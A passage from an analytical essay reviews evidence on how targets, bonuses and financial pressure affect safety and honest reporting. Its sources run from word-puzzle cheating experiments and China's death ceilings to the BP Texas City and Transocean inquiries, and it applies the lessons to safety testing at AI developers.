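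The multitask model also predicts that a higher bonus rate shifts more effort to the rewarded task. Hong and colleagues set every bonus by the same formula, so their data do not show how quickly quality falls as the reward grows. At an AI developer, a successful launch could add several years' salary to the value of an employee's shares, far more than the 40 percent that the factory workers received.

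### Goals without money

Psychologists have studied people who receive a target but no payment for reaching it. Their experiments come closer than the factory study to isolating the effect of a metric. As Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Goals Gone Wild*, hundreds of experiments have found that people achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. These results support the view that a vague safety promise will get less effort than a precise one, at least on the part of the work the goal describes.

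Giving people a goal for one part of a task can lead them to neglect the rest. Staw and Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a business college brochure, that contained grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Some students had the goal of correcting the grammar, some had the goal of correcting the content, and some were told only to do their best. The last group was more likely to correct both kinds of error. No money depended on the result, so the goal alone narrowed the students' attention. A safety tester with a list of required checks might similarly overlook a problem outside the list that a tester without one would notice.

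Setting goals for both parts of a job may not stop people from neglecting one of them. Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave people choosing stocks one goal for the quantity of their work and another for its quality. When both goals were difficult, the participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Quality had a target, so the lack of one can't explain the neglect. But the participants had no rule for trading quality off against quantity, and quality was probably also harder to measure. The result suggests that an AI developer could set a safety goal alongside a demanding release schedule and still sacrifice safety to meet the schedule.

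Ordóñez and colleagues also cite several studies in which specific goals made people worse at complex tasks. In an air traffic control simulation, a performance goal interfered with learning the job. A person concentrating on a target has less reason to try other methods, which could be a serious problem in AI safety research, where the best methods are still unknown. Ordóñez and colleagues argue against overusing goals and give no effect sizes for the proofreading or stock-choosing experiments, so their article shows that these side effects can occur but not how large they usually are.

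### Misreporting near a target

A metric also gives people a result to misreport. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested this in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. They gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. They told some students only to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third group the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they reached it. In a pilot study, only about one in ten participants had made nine words.

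The students then checked their own answers against a dictionary and recorded whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and their claims in separate sealed boxes and believed that nobody could connect the two. The researchers could match them through a set of letters unique to each student, but never learned anyone's name.

| Instruction | Students | Average valid words per round | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | False claims after making eight words |
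|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.46 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 5.83 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Goal of nine words and $2 a round | 53 | 6.17 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

The goals did not raise the number of valid words by a statistically significant amount, but more students made false claims. Students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them, which carelessness does not explain, since it should produce both mistakes equally. False claims were most common when a student was one word short of the goal.

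The difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that money added to the effect of the goal. The evidence that the goal had an effect without money is also weak. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the goal had no effect, was 0.048 in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.096, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

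A student with eight words is in a similar position to an AI safety team whose model has scored just above the limit for release. The team can get the model to pass by rerunning the test, dropping a disputed question or rounding a figure down. However, Schweitzer and colleagues stress that their students expected complete anonymity, and that goals may not increase dishonesty much where others can check performance. An outside evaluator who reran the tests would remove much of the opportunity to cheat.

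### A fine that weakened a norm

Payments and penalties can also change how people understand an obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

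At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine about three months later. One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that the small fine showed parents that nothing worse would happen to them if they were late. The researchers followed the parents for only a few weeks after the fine ended, so the old norm could have recovered later.

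Under either interpretation, an AI developer that deducted a small sum from a manager's bonus for each skipped safety test could cause the manager to skip more of them. The manager might previously have thought of the tests as a duty and would now know the price of skipping one. A much larger deduction, or a rule that the model could not ship without the tests, would not invite the manager to decide that skipping a test was worth the money. The day-care experiment does not show how large a penalty must be to deter people, because all six centres charged the same amount.

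### From workshop tasks to AI development

These experiments show cause and effect mainly for short, simple tasks under terms set by someone else. In Fujian, output rose as much in the second half of the bonus round as in the first, but the round lasted only a day. Over a year, customers might return faulty clocks and managers might start tracing errors to individuals, which would make workers somewhat more careful again. Workers might also learn which faults never lead to returns and take less care to avoid them.

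A more basic difference is that executives help decide what the company measures and may negotiate the pay plan meant to discipline them. A factory worker can respond to a quantity bonus only by working differently, while a chief executive can also change the target, move its date or replace the person who reports on it, which no participant in these experiments could do.

Rare disasters are almost impossible to study with such experiments. Suppose that a launch bonus doubled the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 launches to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 launches with the bonus and as many without it. They would have to study more frequent events instead, such as skipped tests, and assume that these lead to disasters.

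The inspectors in Fujian could also tell on the same day whether a clock was faulty. Some faults in an AI model may appear only after years of use, and an experimenter might be no better at finding them than the company is. Researchers could partly solve this problem by planting known faults in a model and offering some testers a bonus for finishing early. They could then compare how many planted faults each group missed to see whether the bonus made testers less careful, but this would only cover kinds of fault that the researchers already knew how to create.

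## Statistical studies of companies and governments

Researchers who study executives and government officials mostly rely on records of what companies and governments have done, because they can rarely assign commercial pressure or safety bonuses at random. Companies that differ in pressure or pay usually differ in other ways too, so the value of each study depends on how well it rules out those differences as explanations.

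### Profit forecasts and shortages of cash

Stock analysts publish forecasts of large companies' profits, and a company's share price usually falls when it misses the forecast. Managers who expect to fall slightly short can close the gap by postponing spending or getting more work out of their staff. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this makes work more dangerous, using workplace injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Companies that met or just beat the forecast had significantly higher rates of injury and illness than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

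*Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017), a summary from Ozel's university, reports a difference in injuries of roughly 12 percent. Ozel himself gives a range of 10 to 15 percent in the summary. At 12 percent, a workplace that would otherwise have 50 injuries a year would have six more.

Injuries were highest at companies that only just met or beat their forecasts. Financial trouble doesn't explain this, because the companies that missed their forecasts should then have had the most injuries. Nor does being busy, since injuries should then have been highest at companies that beat their forecasts comfortably. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

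That spending can include training and supervision, but a fall in the total doesn't show that managers cut safety in particular. Ozel told Magelssen that overworked employees might "inadvertently ignore the safety procedures themselves", so some of the harm may have been an unintended side effect. Managers who stretch to meet a forecast may also care less about safety in any year. The study's correlation therefore fits the pressure explanation well but doesn't prove it.

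The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more, and at companies with more government business. Each of these conditions makes an injury more costly for the company or brings in an outsider who checks safety, so they resemble the incentives that metrics and a link to pay would provide. But union workplaces and government contractors differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result.

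Companies already recorded workplace injuries for the regulator, but pressure seems to have increased injuries. Having a metric was therefore not enough to protect safety.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after negative shocks to its cash flow, and fell after positive ones. The debt result proves little by itself, because a badly run company might have both large debts and dangerous workplaces. The cash flow results are better evidence of cause, since a shock can change what a company can afford while leaving the same managers in charge. The paper used several methods to isolate such changes, and all found effects in the same direction.

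The fall in injuries after positive shocks suggests that the neglect is partly due to cost, not only to missing incentives. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, so cutting safety often left shareholders worse off too. An AI developer with plenty of cash would not face this financial pressure, but it could still face the pressure to meet a deadline or a forecast that Caskey and Ozel studied.

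### What became of general promises to stakeholders

Injury rates are a measured objective. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita have studied companies' promises, with no metric attached, to look after their stakeholders (employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders).

More than thirty American states have laws that allow directors to consider stakeholders' interests when deciding whether to sell a company. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel examined more than a hundred sales under these laws to private equity firms, which often cut costs after a purchase. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), they report that directors negotiated gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but made very little use of their power to protect anyone else. The few protections they obtained had almost no practical effect. In *Stakeholder Capitalism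 in the Time of Covid*, they found a similar pattern in sales during the pandemic, although many companies had by then publicly promised to serve stakeholders.

The most prominent of those promises came in 2019, when more than 180 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, committing them to deliver value to all stakeholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined more than a hundred of the signatories and found that, at the end of 2020, most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders asked companies how they would carry out the statement, most companies replied that it required no changes. In a separate review of pay, *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita found that many signatories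 also continued to base the chief executive's pay only on financial results.

These studies support the claim that an objective with no metric, trade-off rule or pay link usually loses when it conflicts with money. A company sale is a good test because money a buyer spends on guaranteeing jobs can't go to shareholders. However, the studies do not show that the missing terms caused the result, since they have no comparison group of companies whose promises to stakeholders came with metrics and bonuses. They examine documents and sale terms, not how workers fared afterwards. A company that believed it already treated stakeholders well might also have seen no need to change its guidelines.

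The sale laws are weaker than a public benefit charter because they permit directors to consider other interests but do not require them to. If directors rarely use this permission, there is some reason to doubt that they would do much under a charter's loose duty.

### Publishing the safety records of mines

Some of the best evidence that a metric can improve safety comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the stock market regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The same records were already public elsewhere, so the law changed who was likely to read them. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

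Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, while output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent. This is stronger evidence of cause than a simple before-and-after study, because changes that affected all mines would have shown up in both groups. Mine owners could have lowered the injury figure by reporting fewer injuries, but they could not have lowered citations this way because inspectors issue them. The small loss of output also suggests that the owners gave up some production for safety.

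The law did not tie anyone's pay to the figures. Its effect may have come from investors, who could now see safety records next to profits, or from managers who expected investors to look. Either way, the mines already had a safety metric, and it had more effect once companies reported it to people who could put pressure on them.

### Death ceilings in China

In 2004, after a series of severe accidents, China's central government linked provincial officials' promotions to safety. Until then, promotion had depended mainly on economic growth. The government gave each province annual "death ceilings", which were the most accidental deaths it could report in categories such as coal mining, railways, road traffic and fire. Exceeding a ceiling put the province's officials' promotions at risk. The *People's Daily* published the ceilings and the reported deaths, so the system had a metric, a target,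 a career incentive and publicity.

Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, tested whether officials had reported the figures honestly. For each province, year and category, they divided reported deaths by the ceiling, so a ratio above one meant failure. If officials had only tried to make work and roads safer, chance would have left similar numbers of provinces just under and just over the ceiling, since nobody can control the exact number of accidental deaths. Instead, many ratios lay at or just below one and very few just above it. For total deaths, a drop that sharp would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times.

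In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gave the example of a province that is allowed 1,300 deaths and makes sure to report 1,300 but never 1,301. Figures for the first three quarters of the year generally showed no such break at the ceiling, so the break appeared only when officials knew how close they were to the limit. It was smallest for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

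Fisman and Wang describe one way officials could lower the count. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the accident, so officials near the limit had an incentive to keep badly injured people alive for a week. Officials also had some freedom to decide which deaths counted as workplace deaths. In 2005, China reported almost the same rate of workplace deaths as the United States, a much richer country, which suggests large-scale under-reporting even in the early years.

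The ceilings may still have saved lives. Officials may have prevented many deaths through better inspection and then manipulated the reporting of only the last few in December. Fisman and Wang could not tell how much of the fall was real, because they had no independent count of deaths. The bunching is good evidence that the targets led to manipulation, but the overall fall is weak evidence that they improved safety, since growing wealth or better hospitals could also have reduced deaths.

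Some provinces added "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made local officials' careers depend on meeting local ceilings. Provinces adopted these rules in different years, so Fisman and Wang could compare the change in each province after its rule with changes in other provinces over the same period. The chance of exceeding a ceiling was 19 percent without a rule, and about 10 percentage points lower after a province adopted one during the study. The estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent.

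Fisman and Wang summarise this as a larger decline in deaths where municipal officials also had safety incentives, but their detailed results are more ambiguous. The rules made no clear difference to how far deaths fell relative to the ceiling. Among provinces that met their ceilings, the figures looked almost the same with the rules as without them. Local rules may have led local officials to prevent accidents that would have pushed their province over its ceiling. They may also have made it easier for local and provincial officials to agree on a false number, by giving both a reason to want a low one.

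The system also weakened the reward for doing very well. A province that reported 10 percent fewer deaths could expect a ceiling about 5 percent lower the next year, so a large improvement made the next target harder to meet. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials inflated deaths to keep future ceilings high, but the effect may partly explain why so few of them reported deaths far below the limit.

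Deaths are unusually hard to hide. As Fisman told the AEA, "in a very literal sense, there is a body count". The result is therefore more worrying for softer measures, such as an AI developer's count of completed safety tests or its judgement that a model is below a capability threshold, which would be much easier to adjust. Fisman concluded that people who design strong incentives should expect both real effort and manipulation, not that such incentives are bad.

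### Politically connected firms

The promotion rules might have had the most effect on companies that inspectors had been leaving alone. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, construction, chemicals and other dangerous industries between 2008 and 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had previously held a senior government post, such as mayor of the city where it was based. Connected companies had two to three times the worker death rate of unconnected ones, after adjusting for size, industry and other differences.

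The gap remained when Fisman and Wang compared the same company in years with and without a connected executive, so permanent differences between companies can't explain it. In years without a fatal accident, connected companies had no reported major safety violations, while about 5 percent of comparable companies did, but the number of cases was too small to rule out chance. Fisman and Wang conclude that connections probably let companies avoid the cost of complying with safety rules. For example, the government required construction companies to set aside 2 percent of project costs for safety, so evading the rule could noticeably raise profits.

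After provinces adopted promotion rules, the average death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and by 30 percent at others. Worker deaths were already falling throughout the sample, so these figures overstate the rules' effect. But the gap between connected and unconnected companies nearly disappeared after the rules, even when Fisman and Wang controlled for year-to-year changes in each province. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that rewarding safety repairs neglect. It fits a simple explanation, that inspectors had thought powerful companies were not worth confronting until their own promotions were at stake.

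However, provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that depended more on coal mining were more likely to do so. Fisman and Wang therefore call the evidence suggestive. They also could not rule out that well-connected companies and newly worried inspectors hid more deaths after the rules came in. To address under-reporting, they looked separately at severe accidents, but they used this check only to confirm the effect of connections, not the effect of the promotion rules.

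The rules may also have shifted neglect from safety to pollution. After provinces adopted them, connected companies became less likely than others to be fined for pollution. Fisman and Wang suggest that these companies began using their influence to escape environmental rules instead of safety rules. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the fall in deaths, but we would expect it from the multitask problem when inspectors' careers depend on deaths and not on pollution.

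Executives had less at stake than the inspectors. Connected executives often left their companies in the year after a fatal accident, but in 19 of the 26 cases that Fisman and Wang traced, the executive took a high-level post at another company.

### Executive pay tied to ESG targets

Companies have tried to give executives a personal stake in environmental, social or governance (ESG) targets, such as workplace safety, by tying part of their pay to them. In *ESG Overperformance*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) read the 2023 pay disclosures of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. They found that 315 tied some executive pay to ESG targets, nearly always through the annual bonus.

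At companies that disclosed enough detail, all the ESG targets in the annual bonus together could change a chief executive's yearly pay by only 2.5 percent on average. Long-term awards, often in shares, made up about 72 percent of target pay. For a chief executive paid $20 million, the ESG targets would be worth $500,000 and the long-term awards about $14.4 million. If those awards were all in shares, a 4 percent fall in the share price would cost more than missing every ESG target. An executive who expected a safety delay to reduce the share price by more than 4 percent would have a financial reason to avoid the delay.

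Executives also nearly always earn the ESG part of their pay. They missed all their financial targets 22 percent of the time, but only 6 of the 247 companies that disclosed ESG results reported missing all their ESG targets. Revenue and profit tend to fall together in a bad year, while injuries, emissions and diversity have little to do with one another. This may explain part of the difference, since companies would rarely miss all their ESG targets at once even if each were hard. The stronger evidence is that 76 percent of the companies met or exceeded every ESG target. A company with three unrelated targets would have to meet each one about 91 percent of the time to have a 76 percent chance of meeting all three.

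Badawi and Bartlett considered two explanations for why companies meet their ESG targets: the companies set ambitious goals and achieve them, or managers get goals they know they will meet. If the first were right, companies that met their targets should have had better ESG scores from rating agencies before or after that year, but they did not. Their shareholders were also more likely to vote against the pay plan, while shareholders of companies that met all their financial targets were not. Badawi and Bartlett think the pattern fits weak oversight better than exceptional performance.

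This evidence is only suggestive. It covers one year of targets and relies on ESG scores, which may be poor measures of what companies do, since rating agencies often disagree about the same company. Other signs of weak oversight, such as measures of how entrenched managers were, did not predict success on ESG targets. The study also compares companies that met their targets with companies that missed some, so it does not test whether linking pay to ESG targets is better than not doing so.

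Workplace safety targets look better than most ESG targets in these data, because executives sometimes miss them, and a target that is sometimes missed is more likely to be a real one. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one target, more than a third missed one for worker safety, usually a rate of recorded injuries calculated by the US government's standard method. But without knowing how many companies had safety targets, one can't say how often they missed them.

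### Two structural objections and the defenders' replies

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that ESG pay has more fundamental problems than easy targets. They reviewed 97 of the largest American companies and found that just over half used ESG measures in setting the chief executive's pay for 2020.

One objection to ESG pay is that any list of targets will be narrow. Companies often rewarded a lower accident rate, but none rewarded the chief executive for better wages or job security. The multitask problem implies that ESG pay could then leave stakeholders worse off overall. Adding targets doesn't solve this, because many things that matter to employees are hard to measure, as is hidden safety work. Executives could also meet some targets without doing any good. For example, a company could reduce its carbon emissions by selling a polluting plant to a buyer that kept supplying it with the same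 goods.

Bebchuk and Tallarita consider their other objection fatal. Chief executives have a lot of influence over the directors who set their pay, so outsiders need to be able to check that a bonus rewards real achievement. They can do so only if the company sets a clear, objective goal, discloses the result, and gives enough context to show how hard the goal was. Only nine companies disclosed both goals and results for any of their ESG targets. Only one, the electricity company Exelon, met all three conditions, and its targets concerned power cuts rather than safety.

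The power company Duke Energy came close to meeting the conditions on safety. It set a target of 0.37 injuries per 100 employees, which would place it in the top tenth of comparable companies, and reported a result of 0.33. But it did not disclose the previous year's rate, so readers cannot tell how demanding the target was. If that rate was also 0.33, for example, executives could have earned the bonus even if safety had become slightly worse.

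Defenders reply that companies use ESG pay more sensibly than this criticism implies. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2022) studied 4,395 public companies in 21 countries between 2011 and 2020. If ESG pay were mainly a way for powerful executives to enrich themselves, it should be more common where pay is unusually high and boards are weak. The study found no link between ESG pay and unusually high pay, and ESG pay was more common at companies with more independent directors. It was also more common at companies and in industries with high emissions, where there is more to improve.

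Cohen and colleagues also found improvements. Companies that included emissions targets in executive pay later reduced their carbon emissions, and companies that adopted ESG pay saw their ESG ratings rise relative to others. Their financial results did not improve and may have worsened slightly, as one would expect if executives gave up some profit for other goals.

Cohen and colleagues call their evidence mainly descriptive and warn against strong claims about cause. Companies were more likely to tie pay to ESG measures if they had already made environmental pledges, or after one of the three largest asset managers had pressed them on environmental issues. When investors demand lower emissions, a company may both adopt a new pay plan and cut its emissions, and it might have made the cuts without the plan. Companies with high emissions also have more room to cut them, whether or not executives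 receive a bonus for doing so.

These findings are more compatible with those of Badawi and Bartlett than they first appear, because a company could adopt ESG pay, improve, and still choose targets that it was sure to meet. The design of the pay plan also seems to matter. Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024), in *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, found better environmental and social performance at companies with explicit pay terms. They collected the exact terms at American companies from 2006 to 2021 by hand, so they could distinguish kinds of ESG pay that most databases treat as the same. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Maas (2018) that also found hard, quantitative targets effective.

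Companies may set explicit pay terms mainly where they already intended to improve. *All Hat and No Cattle* (Efing, Ehmann and colleagues, 2024) found binding ESG targets with significant weight in executive pay only in sectors with a large environmental footprint. In such sectors, better ESG performance often cuts energy costs or avoids penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024). Many large companies in other sectors, especially finance, listed many targets but gave them little weight and left them to the board's discretion.

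If companies tie substantial pay mainly to goals that also serve their profits, the record of ESG pay is weak evidence about goals that conflict with profit, such as delaying a launch for safety tests. An AI developer's safety bonus, like Microsoft's security bonus, would need to be judged by what it rewarded when safety cost the company money.

### Safety clauses and injury rates

Few published studies test whether safety clauses in chief executives' contracts reduce injuries. Simply comparing injuries before and after a company adopts a clause would be misleading, because boards are most likely to add one after a bad year. Suppose a company averages four serious injuries a year but has eight in one year through bad luck, and the board responds by tying part of the chief executive's bonus to injuries. The most likely number for the next year is still four, so the clause would appear to have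 halved injuries even if it had no effect.

A better test would compare companies that added a clause with companies that had an equally bad year but did not add one. Researchers would also need a measure that executives cannot easily influence, such as deaths or inspectors' findings, because supervisors might respond to a clause by discouraging workers from reporting minor injuries or by recording those injuries as first aid. If minor injuries fell steeply while deaths stayed the same, under-reporting would be a likely explanation. Even the death counts would need checking, given what happened in China.

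### Why the evidence on pressure is stronger

The evidence that financial pressure harms safety is more convincing than the evidence that linking pay to safety repairs the harm, partly because companies have less control over the pressure. Analysts set forecasts, and cash flow can fall for reasons unrelated to how a company treats its workers. Careful and careless companies both face such pressure, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But a company chooses its own pay plan, and it is more likely to include safety if its directors already care about safety or its investors demand it. Even if every safety clause worked, its effect would be hard to separate from the reasons for adopting it.

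Unreported injuries also bias the results in opposite directions. A manager who overworks staff to meet a profit forecast has a reason to hide the injuries that follow, so studies of pressure probably understate the damage. When managers earn a bonus for fewer injuries, they have a reason to hide them too, and the hidden injuries make the bonus look more effective than it is.

The failure to find clear benefits from ESG pay is weak evidence against larger incentives, because the bonuses were worth only 2 or 3 percent of pay. China's promotion rules were a much stronger test of incentives, and they may have brought large improvements at the companies that inspectors had been avoiding. They also came with the clearest evidence of manipulation. The improvement most likely to be real was in American mines, and it followed a rule that changed who saw the safety record but did not change anyone's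 pay.

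## Accident inquiries in other industries

Accident investigators can read a company's emails and question its managers, so they can see how its metrics and bonuses worked in practice. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, federal investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews. Such inquiries rarely establish how much a particular incentive mattered, but they show what managers knew and what their bonuses rewarded.

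### Measuring the wrong danger

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at the Texas refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injured another 180.

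According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP had measured and rewarded personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls) but had given much less attention to process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). Cost counted for 50 percent of the refinery's bonus plan and safety for 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the plan's only safety metric was the rate of recorded injuries, which a corroded pipe would not affect unless it burst and injured someone.

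The refinery had process safety metrics, such as the number of relief valves tested, but they were not used in managers' contracts or bonuses. BP also had a trade-off rule of sorts, which required its chief executive to consider how the safety consequences of any action would affect long-term shareholder value and barred employees from substituting their own attitude to risk for the shareholders'. This is close to Jensen's proposal that companies rank everything by its effect on their market value. A supervisor could not have used BP's rule to decide whether to start a unit with a broken gauge. More specific rules covered start-ups, but managers did not enforce them.

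A change to the refinery's bonus formula comes close to a test of the pay link. Until 2003, the formula included the share of process safety tasks completed, such as repairs recommended by an audit. The refinery completed 95 percent of these tasks in 2002 and 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. Its process safety manager said that the rate had fallen since the metric was removed from the formula. The fall is consistent with the multitask problem, but budgets and managers were also changing, so the bonus may not explain all of it. The 95 percent figure may also have been inflated, because the investigators found that staff often ticked off safety steps they had not carried out.

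The injury rate also gave executives a reason to ignore other warning signs. Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the refinery reported its best injury rate ever. Three workers died in 2004, but BP's managers still raised the site's bonus scores. They decided against intervening further at Texas City because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that their safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

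Consultants who surveyed the refinery's staff in late 2004 heard another explanation, that injuries and budgets counted for or against managers immediately, while the consequences of neglecting equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch". Managers at Texas City changed often, so many could expect to have left by then. An annual bonus would not solve this problem unless it rewarded maintenance in the year it was done.

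The inquiries disagreed about how far cost-cutting was to blame. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure had impaired process safety. BP had asked for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again for 2005, although the head of the refinery got part of the second cut reversed. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, agreed that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for good process safety. But it did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, and it saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith. BP told Pitcher, a reporter for *Personnel Today*, that it strongly disagreed with many of the Chemical Safety Board's findings. If BP's managers sincerely believed that the refinery was safe, part of the failure was that they misread the evidence, not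 that they neglected safety, and a bonus tied to the same injury rate would have made the misreading worse.

Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, gave safety more weight than BP did and had a metric for how serious each incident could have been. On 20 April 2010 its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still paid its executives part of their safety bonus for that year, and its amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*, sets out the calculation.

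| Measure | Share of target bonus | Paid, as a share of target bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of recorded injuries | 12.5% | 0% |
| Rate of potential severity | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% |
| New business software | 15% | 27.9% |
| Total | 100% | 44.8% |

The injury rate counted a death the same as any injury that needed more than minor first aid. It came to 0.74 per 200,000 hours worked, against a target of 0.73, which would have earned executives 95 percent of that part of the bonus. The severity measure scored each incident by the harm it could have done, from 1 point for an injury needing minor first aid to 30 points for a death. If each of the nine employees' deaths scored 30 points, together they made up 270 of the year's 7,133 points. Transocean would still have met its severity target with another 18 deaths. Neither measure tracked how reliably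 crews kept wells under control, and the rig was destroyed after its crew lost control of a well.

Under the formula, executives would have earned 115 percent of their target for safety. The chief executive recommended removing the part for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed because of the deaths, which reduced the payout by 11.9 percent of the target bonus. The chief executive's target bonus was $900,000, so he lost about $107,000. His long-term award for the year, in share options and units, had a target value of $5.4 million. Missing the cash flow target cost the executives 50 percent of their target bonus, about four times as much as the committee took away for the deaths.

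The committee had been stricter in 2009, when it cancelled the executives' entire bonus after four deaths in four regions. The harsher penalty followed the year with fewer deaths. It did not prevent the 2010 disaster, although one company's record over two years is weak evidence about deterrence. A rule set in advance, such as no safety bonus after any death from a lost well, would have left the committee less room to decide that the executives still deserved part of the bonus.

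Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was the "best year in safety performance" in its history. The claim was defensible by the company's own measures, since its injury rate had fallen in each of the two previous years. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the statement "the corporate public relations blunder of the year", and the US stock market regulator asked Transocean to explain the basis for it more fully. Dittrick, in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*, reports that within days of the press coverage the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

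### Pressure without profit

Organisations with no shareholders can also neglect safety. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. On re-entry, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the organisation of NASA, the US space agency, as much as the foam.

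NASA's design requirements already clearly prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the shuttle. But foam had broken off on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of its booster rockets. Managers ordered a study but let two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, fly before engineers had finished it.

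Before the 2003 Columbia accident, NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Some managers had a screensaver counting down to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the deadline may have begun to influence decisions, including how managers dealt with a foam strike in October 2002. It did not attribute those decisions to bonuses. Managers could easily see whether they were falling behind schedule, while the risk from foam was uncertain and earlier shuttles had survived foam strikes.

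While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board found that NASA, which normally required proof that a shuttle was safe, had instead required the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. They could not do so without pictures. A trade-off rule needs to specify who must prove what, because "stop unless it is safe" and "continue unless it is dangerous" lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is missing. The testers in the hypothetical 1 March launch would probably not get the three more weeks they argued for if they first had to prove that the model was dangerous.

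The Board recommended an independent engineering authority to control safety requirements and decide on any exceptions. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. This is the remedy of separating jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

At Stafford Hospital, the centre of England's Mid Staffordshire scandal, basic care had no precise targets, although the objectives competing with it did. Between 2005 and 2009, staff left some patients in soiled bedding and others without help to eat or drink. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the hospital's leaders had put acceptable care second to waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and "foundation trust" status, which would give them more independence. To save about £10 million in 2006–07, they cut more than 150 posts.

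The government required emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that hospital chief executives could lose their jobs for missing key targets, a stronger incentive than most bonuses. Helene Donnelly, a nurse at Stafford, told the inquiry that senior colleagues expected staff to record false waiting times. The targets therefore drew attention away from care and encouraged misreporting, as the word-puzzle experiments and the Chinese death ceilings would suggest.

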